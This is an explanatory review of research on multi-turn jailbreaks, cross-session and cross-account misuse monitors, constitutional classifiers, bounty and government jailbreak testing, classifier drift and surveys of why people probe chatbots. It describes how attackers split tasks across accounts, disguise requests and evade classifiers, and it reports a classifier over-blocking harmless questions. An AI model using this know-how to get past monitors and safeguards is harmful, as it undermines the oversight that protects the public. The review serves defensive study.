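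The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. On GPT-4o, the foot-in-the-door method succeeded 87% of the time according to its own judge, but only 18% of the time when three judges had to agree. Crescendo fell much less, from 74% to 65%. The 71% for foot-in-the-door on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' table may therefore be far too high if their judge was similarly lenient. The gap between the table's rows is safer evidence than the figures themselves, although a lenient judge might also overrate a long chat about related topics.

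With a small budget and all three judges, Crescendo did best on three of the four target models, succeeding on 67% of requests to GPT-4o. On GPT-5, it succeeded on 18%, and X-Teaming, the best method there, succeeded on 25%. Multi-turn probing still worked on GPT-5, but much less often than the original papers' success rates suggest.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between methods to see which ones mattered. The part that writes the messages explained most of the variation, while the parts that repair failed messages and control when to retry mattered less. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the conversation so far, whereas the three weaker methods plan their messages in advance. This fits the idea that adaptation helps. Over many runs, random variation within Crescendo's single strategy did about as well as X-Teaming's prepared list, so a prober doesn't need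 a large stock of strategies.

### How much of the conversation is necessary?

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested the role of length by shortening successful automated attacks of up to five messages. They removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote fresh replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that gets as far as the full attack did.

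In 111 successful five-message attacks, the effective horizon (the number of messages needed for the attack to work) averaged 51% of the original length. More than half of the two-message attacks needed only the last message.

This result is more compatible with Li and colleagues' finding than it first appears, even though half of a deliberately built conversation was dispensable. A few well-chosen early messages can matter even if a longer series adds nothing. Wei, Lee and Erichson studied attackers that search as they go, so some of the early messages were probably failed attempts. They stress that the removed messages may still have helped the attacker find the ones that worked.

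According to all three papers, length alone is a poor explanation for why probing over many messages works. Extra messages help when the prober uses them to learn something or prepare the next request, but they help very little when they only repeat a refused request. This explains why Li and colleagues gained so little from repetition and why Zhang and colleagues' attackers did so much worse when they had fewer chances to explore.

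Wei, Lee and Erichson found a similar pattern when they trained a defence that decides, after each message, whether to let the conversation continue. They originally scored each decision partly by everything that happened later in the conversation, but scoring it by the current message's outcome alone worked nearly as well. This simplifies training, but the defence still read the conversation, so the result does not show that a single-message filter is enough.

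### Defences that read the whole conversation

Many filters check only single exchanges, so the obvious remedy is to give the monitor more of the conversation. *DeepContext* (2026) describes a detector that updates a running memory of risk with each message. *THRD* (2026) uses a language model, without extra training, to infer the user's cumulative intent.

The toxicology student is a problem for both approaches, and *TRACE* (2026) deals with it most directly. Its monitor has to make the strongest case for both an innocent and a hostile reading before scoring the conversation. It checks whether a reasonable person with the stated purpose would ask these questions in this order, or whether the follow-ups keep narrowing towards the risky details.

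A monitor also has to act at the right time, particularly when the model is an agent. An alarm is of little use after an agent has sent someone's passwords to a stranger. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore marks a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so an alarm at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

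The study tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts covering task decomposition (splitting up a harmful task) and prompt injection. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, monitors that judged the agent's actions would rank the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time for task decomposition and 99% for prompt injection. Monitors that judged only the content of the messages scored 52% on prompt injection, barely better than chance.

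The monitors were much worse at timing. When the user had split up the task, every monitor did poorly at raising its first alarm inside the window, even though the window was typically ten messages long. A developer who looked only at the 95% would trust the system far too much. The transcripts were also artificial, since a language model wrote the agent's side and simulated its tools. Real attackers may be more inventive.

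Gong and colleagues' defence, D-Judge, interferes with the feedback the prober gets instead. It rewords each of the model's replies so that the meaning stays the same but an automated judge scores its harmfulness incorrectly. The attacking program then revises its messages based on that misleading score. In tests on GPT-4o, D-Judge reduced the success of all five multi-turn methods tested, with a small loss of quality on ordinary tasks. It should do much less against a human prober, who can read the reworded answer directly.

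### Linking sessions and accounts

Reading a whole conversation doesn't help if the prober has divided the task among several conversations. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured the advantage of doing this by testing nine models on two harmful tasks that were already split into parts. The average attack success rate was 19% when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37% when each had its own session. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of what the task required. Spreading out the parts made no meaningful difference on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

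Their defence, also called Magnet, records what users have obtained, regardless of what they say they want. Experts first list the components of each kind of harm. The system checks every session for those components, adds any it finds to the user's record, and raises an alarm when the record contains enough components from one list. Each component counts once and stays on the record, so hundreds of innocent sessions can't dilute the evidence.

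In a test with 336 scenarios, a detector that examined each session separately caught 45% of the attacks, and Magnet caught 75%. Most alarms from both were correct. But Magnet can detect only harms that experts have listed in advance, and it is designed for attackers who use one account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that an attacker uses a single account. Some of the same researchers had argued in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) that nobody can detect this kind of misuse from individual prompts, and that a defence must keep a record across separate users' conversations. Criminals and spies do split their work, and Anthropic exposed one such operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

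Brown and colleagues' monitor sorts conversations into groups with similar content, whichever account they come from. It compares each new request only with a summary of each group, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would be far too slow for a large service. An ordinary monitor gives every request a suspicion score. When a group contains enough suspicious material, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together. This happens so rarely that about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

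The researchers split each cyberattack among many accounts and hid the attacks in a simulated stream of innocent conversations. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of the attacks, compared with 75% for an ordinary monitor with a similar false positive rate. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, it caught 66%, compared with 55%. The new monitor also tended to catch attacks earlier, before they reached the most damaging stages.

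The second result is closer to real life, but it still makes the monitor look better than it would in practice, because harmful conversations are surely rarer than one in 100. The monitor wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the innocent conversations. In a stream of 27,200 innocent conversations and 272 harmful ones, it would interrupt about 400 innocent conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones.

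Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found weaknesses, which the team used to improve it. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, an unexpected benefit. People refining a jailbreak tend to reuse versions of it, even after switching accounts, and the repeated attempts end up in the same group.

### When nothing connects the accounts

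Brown and colleagues' method depends on the parts of an attack resembling one another more than they resemble innocent requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when this condition does not hold.

Three accounts might each ask for one piece of a harmful task, when innocent people often ask for those pieces too. The accounts could all belong to one attacker, or to three strangers who never share their answers. The service's records would be identical in both cases, so any monitor that relies on them must either block the strangers along with the attacker or let the attacker through. A better classifier would not help, because the records don't show who ends up with the answers.

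Sun and colleagues prove that a good defence is still possible if innocent people make such requests from established accounts while attackers use new ones, because the monitor can then treat a new account as a warning sign. That advantage disappears if attackers can retry. At any fixed, low rate of false positives, their chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

They also tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task the defences had not seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

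The 1% limit is strict because it covers only people who ask for the same things as the attackers. If their requests made up 1% of innocent traffic, blocking a fifth of them would refuse only 0.2% of all innocent requests. The refusals would fall repeatedly on people who need those pieces for ordinary work, so a company might reasonably decide against blocking that many, although the arithmetic allows it.

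To limit probing spread over many messages, a service can also verify its users' identities, make new accounts expensive, or restrict how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks make it easier to link accounts, but they also exclude some legitimate users and give the company more information about the rest.

### The cost in privacy

A monitor can't connect today's request with last week's unless some record of last week's is kept. Many businesses had agreements for "zero data retention", under which an AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes an exception that took effect on 9 June 2026. For its most capable models, the company keeps prompts and replies for 30 days for safety purposes, on every platform that offers those models. Users of its consumer apps saw no change,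 because Anthropic already kept their conversations for that purpose.

Anthropic argued that it could not detect sophisticated misuse without information from several sessions and accounts. But its talks with more than 100 business customers showed that retaining data conflicted with their own data rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found models that required retention difficult to use. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring with the option of keeping the stored data in cloud systems that the customer controls. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the public beta began in November 2026. The 30-day retention rule remains standard for other business customers.

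OpenAI took a different approach in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow signal about the kind of activity involved. The prompts and replies stay on the customer's systems, or are encrypted on OpenAI's systems with a key the customer holds.

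Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks the design is feasible but expects verification to be difficult. OpenAI receives an alert without the conversation that caused it, so it can't easily tell a real attack from a false positive. The customer has to investigate and can choose whether to share the evidence, which works well for a bank with a dishonest employee but much less well when the customer is the attacker.

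## How are safety classifiers tested, and how well do they hold?

A safety classifier has to decide while the user waits for a reply, unlike a monitor that links sessions and accounts, which can take days to gather evidence. Developers test these classifiers mainly by inviting people to get past them. A classifier that blocked everything would pass that test, so developers also measure how many ordinary requests it blocks. They measure how much computing it needs as well.

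### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's design, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list includes permitted subjects to keep the classifier from flagging all chemistry as harmful.

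A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, then writes questions and answers for every category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks, some spread over several messages. The researchers add innocent questions and train a language model on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless. If a new danger appears, the company can add it to the list and generate new examples without waiting for attackers to supply them.

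The 2025 system used two classifiers. One checked the user's message before the model began to answer, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Chat services show text as the model writes it, so a classifier that checked only the finished answer would detect harmful text after the user had already seen it.

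After a block on Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also uses more powerful classifiers offline, where speed matters less, to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks.

### Ten questions and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, a narrower goal than stopping every bad answer. They reason that an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need detailed help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that works on one question now and then is of little use to that person, while a universal jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards.

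Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, reports that 183 took an active part over two months. To succeed, a participant had to use one method to get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Language models graded each answer against a checklist of details it should contain.

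In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When the researchers required about the same detail as the unguarded model, nobody got more than six answered. The researchers traced one apparent success to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that the target was a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His criticism is fair, since the participants did extract some harmful information that the headline result leaves out. Universal jailbreaks are still a reasonable thing to measure for a weapon that takes many steps to make. They are a poorer measure for cyberattacks, where an attacker may need only one answer about one flaw.

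The prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but nobody rewrote the failed prompts, as a human tester would. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. They also required 23.7% more computation.

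In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, all of whom got past the first question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and a second borderline. The second was borderline because its inventor had fed in parts of one answer and had to change the method for some of the other questions.

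Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. Both points are fair, but a determined attacker has longer than a week. The bounty and the public challenge had different questions and rules but took roughly similar effort, and only the challenge produced a universal jailbreak. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

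### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the 2025 design. Some testers scattered a request through harmless material, and others got the model to answer in terms that looked harmless on their own. Both methods worked because neither classifier saw the question and the answer together.

Disguises of this kind also make the model less competent. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% under one disguise and 49% under another. An answer that gets past the classifier may therefore be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between 32% and 49% suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

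The researchers' remedy was a single classifier that checks each part of the answer alongside the question. It needed 50% more computing than the 2025 design. To reduce this, they added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange first and sends only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The lighter classifier can be allowed many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

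The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model produces internally as it writes. The model already produces these numbers, so the probe needs almost no extra computation.

A probe that judges unfinished text is hard to train because the training labels apply to whole answers. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to dangerous instructions, that paragraph is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other, so ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for it towards 50%. The researchers instead weight each token's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's current score for harm. Tokens that look harmless then count for very little, so the probe can rate the opening as safe with little penalty if the answer later turns harmful, but a confident false alarm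 in a harmless answer is still penalized heavily. They also average the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores with roughly equal weight. This helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. In the comparison below, a bypass counts as serious if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

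| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer checked together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clearly large. The gain in robustness is harder to judge because the counts of serious bypasses are so small. Assuming each attempt is independent, testers would find at most one serious bypass almost half the time if the final version were exactly as weak as the one before it, and about 12% of the time if it were as weak as the 2025 design.

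Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one serious bypass took 30 hours to find. Participants found none for the previous version either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results evidently depend on who does the testing as well as how long they spend.

The improvement in false positives is also smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own reconstruction of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. Measured against that reconstruction, the reduction is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less ordinary traffic than the final one.

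OpenAI has a similar two-stage system for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage only checks whether a conversation concerns biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter sends harmless conversations, such as students' biology homework, to the second stage, but a prober can evade the filter only by hiding that the conversation is about biology.

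### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Chemical weapons are a relatively easy subject for a classifier, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make them. Cybersecurity is much harder, since defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, removing stolen data | Block |
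| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning a flaw into a working attack, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until the company can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

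Even the prohibited category includes things that defenders do, such as evading antivirus software to test it. Anthropic prohibits them because it thinks attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do. The high-risk category is the everyday work of professionals whom companies hire to break into their systems. A criminal's request can have exactly the same wording and differ only in who is asking and whether they have permission.

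Searching for software flaws can be classed as high risk or low risk, depending on what other companies' models can do. As those models improve, the same request can move from high risk to low risk. The classifier's developers then have to move the boundary between the categories, or the classifier will keep blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere.

Anthropic's safety margin largely overlaps with the low-risk category. Anthropic took a similar approach to biology, blocking nearly all questions on the subject when it launched the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after launch, asking "What is protein?" sent the user to the weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer.

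A prober who gets slightly past a classifier's boundary usually reaches something harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches one kind of dangerous help, and a universal one reaches a whole class of it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a bypass, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic considers the bypass minor but still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging.

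### What outside testers found

Companies choose their own tests and decide which results to publish, so outside testing is especially valuable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the main developers, covered two years of its tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

The work required had increased, however. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

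Those two systems don't represent the whole field. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from the institute said that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Even a well-defended model could take only about ten minutes to break when the request fell outside the subjects its developer had worked hardest to protect. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

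The time experts need to break a system is a more informative measure than pass or fail when every system eventually fails, but it also depends on the experts and their tools. In February 2026 the institute published an automated method that needs only the target's responses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, credits that method with making jailbreaks easier to find again. In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. That is close to the seven hours in the 2025 comparison, but the testers had better tools, so defences may still have improved.

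Published accounts of Fable 5's testing differ in emphasis. Anthropic's launch announcement reported no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing, but added that the UK institute "has made progress towards one" in a brief test. According to CNAS, the model's system card says that the institute had a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The accounts are compatible if the jailbreak worked for too few kinds of request to count as universal, but neither states how many it covered. At the end of June, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, though this is much less reassuring given how far a single team had got in a few days.

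Other testers gave more favourable reports. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques with harmful cybersecurity requests, each in a single message, and Fable 5 complied with none. This is good evidence that old techniques no longer work on it, but little evidence about new ones. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the June changes and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

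Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of the later Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest level on the company's own scale, so this doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

Outside testing has also led Anthropic to change its classifiers. American and British government testers found that text in a conversation could mislead some early classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weakness. When the same testers produced a more elaborate universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that method.

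### Why classifiers age

A classifier learns from the jailbreaks that exist when its developer trains it, but people keep inventing new ones. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this becomes a problem for classifiers. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones, dated from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's website. The researchers used visitors' votes to estimate which prompts people were using each day, assuming that half of users would pick a well-known prompt and half would pick one that was gaining votes.

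In one study, a detector was trained on the first month of data and never updated. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Even a 5.5% miss rate is a problem because jailbreakers share the prompts that get through.

Retraining the detector every week solved most of the problem. The detector labelled each week's new prompts itself, and the researchers trained it on those labels, which worked at least as well as human labels. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector they never retrained.

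A system that learns from its own guesses could easily reinforce its mistakes, but this one didn't because jailbreaks changed slowly, and most new ones resembled older ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. It also needed enough human labels at the start. With one week of human labels instead of a month, weekly retraining on its own labels helped much less, and at a 1% false positive rate the detector did slightly worse than it did with no retraining.

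The method also failed on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the data. Among the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other.

A second tool, called active monitoring, did much better on these, catching 51% and 79%. When a message gets a harmful answer, the tool replaces the harmful question with each of ten others and keeps the surrounding text the same. If a test model answers several different kinds of harmful questions, the surrounding text is probably a universal jailbreak, whatever it looks like. The tool was less accurate than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to flag new threats for human analysts.

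They also tested PromptGuard, a small detector released by Meta. It missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, while their own detector missed 2.0% without retraining. The comparison favours their detector because it had trained on a month of data from the same sources.

These figures probably understate how quickly a classifier becomes less effective in use. The prompts are from 2023, each fits in a single message, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. An attacker who studies a particular classifier can search for prompts it misses.

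A classifier can also become less effective without any new jailbreak when the model it guards improves. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a prober and a capable model might converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. This is mismatched generalization again, but between two systems instead of within one. Developers prefer small classifiers because they cost less to run, so this gap in ability is hard to avoid. A probe may be less affected, since it works from the guarded model's internal numbers.

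### Which system did the prober test?

Soon after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of having broken it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing to respond, but that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide real help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Under the broader definition of a jailbreak, getting past the model's own refusals does count, so the dispute was partly about which system Pliny had beaten.

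A test of the model shows whether it is willing to help and whether it is able to, and the result stays roughly the same until the developer releases a new version. A test of the classifier shows where its boundary lies on that day, and the developer can move it overnight. A block doesn't show whether the model would have helped, because the prober never sees the model's answer. It also doesn't mean the request was dangerous, as the protein question shows.

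The only clean way to separate the classifiers' effect from the model's own refusals is to run the same prompts with the classifiers on and off. Anthropic did this with 10,000 prompts and found that the model on its own stopped 14% of them. Most outsiders can't repeat such a test because they can't switch the classifiers off.

The two parts can also change in different directions. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, gave undesirable answers to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. A user of Fable 5.1 might notice the difference only on subjects that the classifiers don't cover.

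How much a prober can learn about a classifier's boundary depends on what the service reveals. When Fable 5 discloses that a weaker model has answered, a legitimate user knows to rephrase or go elsewhere, and a prober learns that the wording triggered the classifier. Anthropic initially hid its limits on help with building frontier AI systems, so neither kind of user got this information. It made those limits visible after complaints. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

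A wide safety margin makes this information less useful to an attacker, because the wordings just inside the boundary are mostly harmless. A prober who wants something dangerous has to go much further and will probably trigger many blocks on the way. Anthropic can investigate accounts that trigger blocks repeatedly.

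## Why do hobbyists and ordinary users probe chatbots?

An account that repeatedly triggers blocks may belong to an attacker, or to one of the many people who are curious, bored or annoyed.

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They screened 3,270 people, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing careless responses, they analysed answers from 906 of these regular users.

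Many people who have got round a refusal wouldn't call it jailbreaking, so the researchers asked about it in plainer terms. In all, 351 people said a chatbot had refused them a task. Of those, 231 had tried to make it produce what it had refused, about half of them more than once. That is two-thirds of the people who had met a refusal and roughly a quarter of regular users, or 9% of all British adults if the sample is representative.

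This very loose definition of jailbreaking includes people who reword a harmless request that the chatbot misread. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene, and another explained that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert themselves wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name for most of what they found.

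Three motives were about equally common. Of the 231 people, 129 wanted to test the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted a particular piece of information, and 103 gave more than one reason. But the questionnaire listed only these three motives, and the researchers added testing limits only after volunteers in a trial run suggested it. Anyone with another motive, such as impressing friends or warning the public, would have had to type it in. "Wanting information" could cover both a blocked medical question and a recipe for drugs. The survey was anonymous, but people with bad intentions still had a reason to hide them.

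In the survey, about 32% of men had tried to get past a chatbot's refusal, compared with 16% of women. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots had also tried more often. But Grosse and Ebert's statistical model, which combined age, gender, education, technical confidence and similar traits, could not predict who had tried.

They suggest that companies may not need to defend strictly against every attempt, and could offer an experimental mode with looser limits. That seems sensible for a novelist writing a gory scene, but it is a worse idea for an office chatbot that can read the payroll, because an employee who is only playing around could still see a colleague's salary.

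### Twenty-eight enthusiasts

The survey covers people who probe occasionally. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who probed often for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and PLOS One published the study in 2025.

The researchers began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. They stopped at 28 because the later interviews added little new. The interviews lasted nearly an hour on average, and the researchers asked people to share their screens and demonstrate what they did.

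Riley Goodside and Simon Willison, who had publicized and named prompt injection a few months earlier, took part. The other participants included professors, an artist, a game designer, a professional penetration tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached 12 people who weren't men, and only four agreed to an interview.

Inie and colleagues wanted to build a theory from what 28 people told them, so they counted very little. They use "most" to mean more than 14 people and "some" to mean four to six. The study is therefore a good source on which motives exist, but it gives little evidence of how common each is.

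Most interviewees probed models because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another wanted a model to write a fight between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and the comic-book character Drax. The model instead wrote a story in which the two sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged, which the interviewee found much funnier.

Curiosity was the other common motive. One interviewee described idly wondering whether a model would do something, then spending an hour or two in "a sort of a trance state of trial and error." Most non-professionals spent 15 minutes to an afternoon on each attempt, or up to a day if they planned to write about it.

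Some interviewees wanted a challenge and turned probing into a game with a fixed target. Players tried to get a model to suggest cannibalism, explain how to raise the dead, or give a recipe for methamphetamine. One person set these challenges for friends and family. A target like raising the dead has no practical use, and presumably appeals to players because a chatbot ought to refuse it.

Interviewees also cared about their standing among peers. Many mentioned the credit they got for adding to the discussion, or the attention a good screenshot attracted. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Another, who used to perform improvised comedy, saw publishing the output and answering the replies as part of the same game. Still, people were careful about credit, and one interviewee insisted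 that most of the examples in a widely read blog post were other people's work.

A few had professional reasons. Some already worked on a company's red team or did research on language or security, and one hoped to be offered a job probing chatbots.

### Worries about harm

Many interviewees also said they worried about what would happen if nobody probed the models in public. One wanted to show that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have the technology under control, and that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately".

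They disagreed about what counted as harm. Several doubted that the rude and offensive answers that made headlines were the most serious problem, and worried more about misinformation, automated hacking and software that relies on a language model for its input or output. One argued that an insult matters little if only the person who provoked it sees it, but that a bot does real damage if strangers can trick it into insulting other people in public.

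One interviewee explained to someone how prompt injection could affect a website that generated illustrated stories for children. That person then tried it, and the site produced pictures of people being beheaded. This didn't require getting past a model's deepest safeguards, and a child might have seen the result.

Inie and colleagues drew two distinctions from these conversations that they had not found in earlier lists of AI harms: whether the user is trying to get harmful output, and whether the output affects the user or someone else. Someone who spends 20 messages goading a chatbot into abuse is unlikely to be shocked by it. But if the same 20 messages make the chatbot reveal private information, the user's persistence doesn't excuse the leak, because the next one may come sooner.

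### What the interviews can't show

Inie and colleagues call what these people do "LLM red teaming", a looser use of the term than usual, since many were not trying to improve anything. They give it five characteristics:

- It is limit-seeking, meaning that people look for behaviour the model's creators did not want.
- It is non-malicious.
- People do it by hand, without automated tools.
- It is a team effort, even when the members only know one another online.
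- It requires an "alchemist mindset", in which people mix things together without knowing why they work.

The last of these fits how the interviewees talked. When the researchers asked them what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering" and four said "red teaming", but others offered "alchemy", "scrying" and "spellcasting". One said "toolbox" was too generous a word for a collection of techniques, because people know what a tool does. The paper's title comes from an interviewee who compared the opening of a prompt to summoning something and the rest to making it obey.

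Two of the other characteristics result largely from how the researchers set up the study. They chose to study people who write prompts by hand, so they were very unlikely to find that the activity was automated. They also treated open sharing of methods as part of the definition and looked for people who did it, so the study would have excluded someone who secretly used the same methods for fraud.

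Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in a recorded video call. The interviews are good evidence that a community of curious, mostly well-meaning people existed in the winter of 2022–23, but they don't show what share of all probers belonged to it. Asking each participant to recommend others also tends to keep a study within one circle of acquaintances. One of the interviewees later joined the researchers to help analyse the data.

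### Twelve strategies

The researchers sorted what the interviewees did into five categories, which contain 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques.

| Category | Strategies | General idea |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding, prompt injection, stylizing | Change the form of the text, or make it look like an instruction from the developer |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning | Use arguments that work on people, or ask innocent-sounding questions that may reveal prejudice |
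| Possible worlds | Emulation, world building | Describe an imaginary machine or a world where different rules apply |
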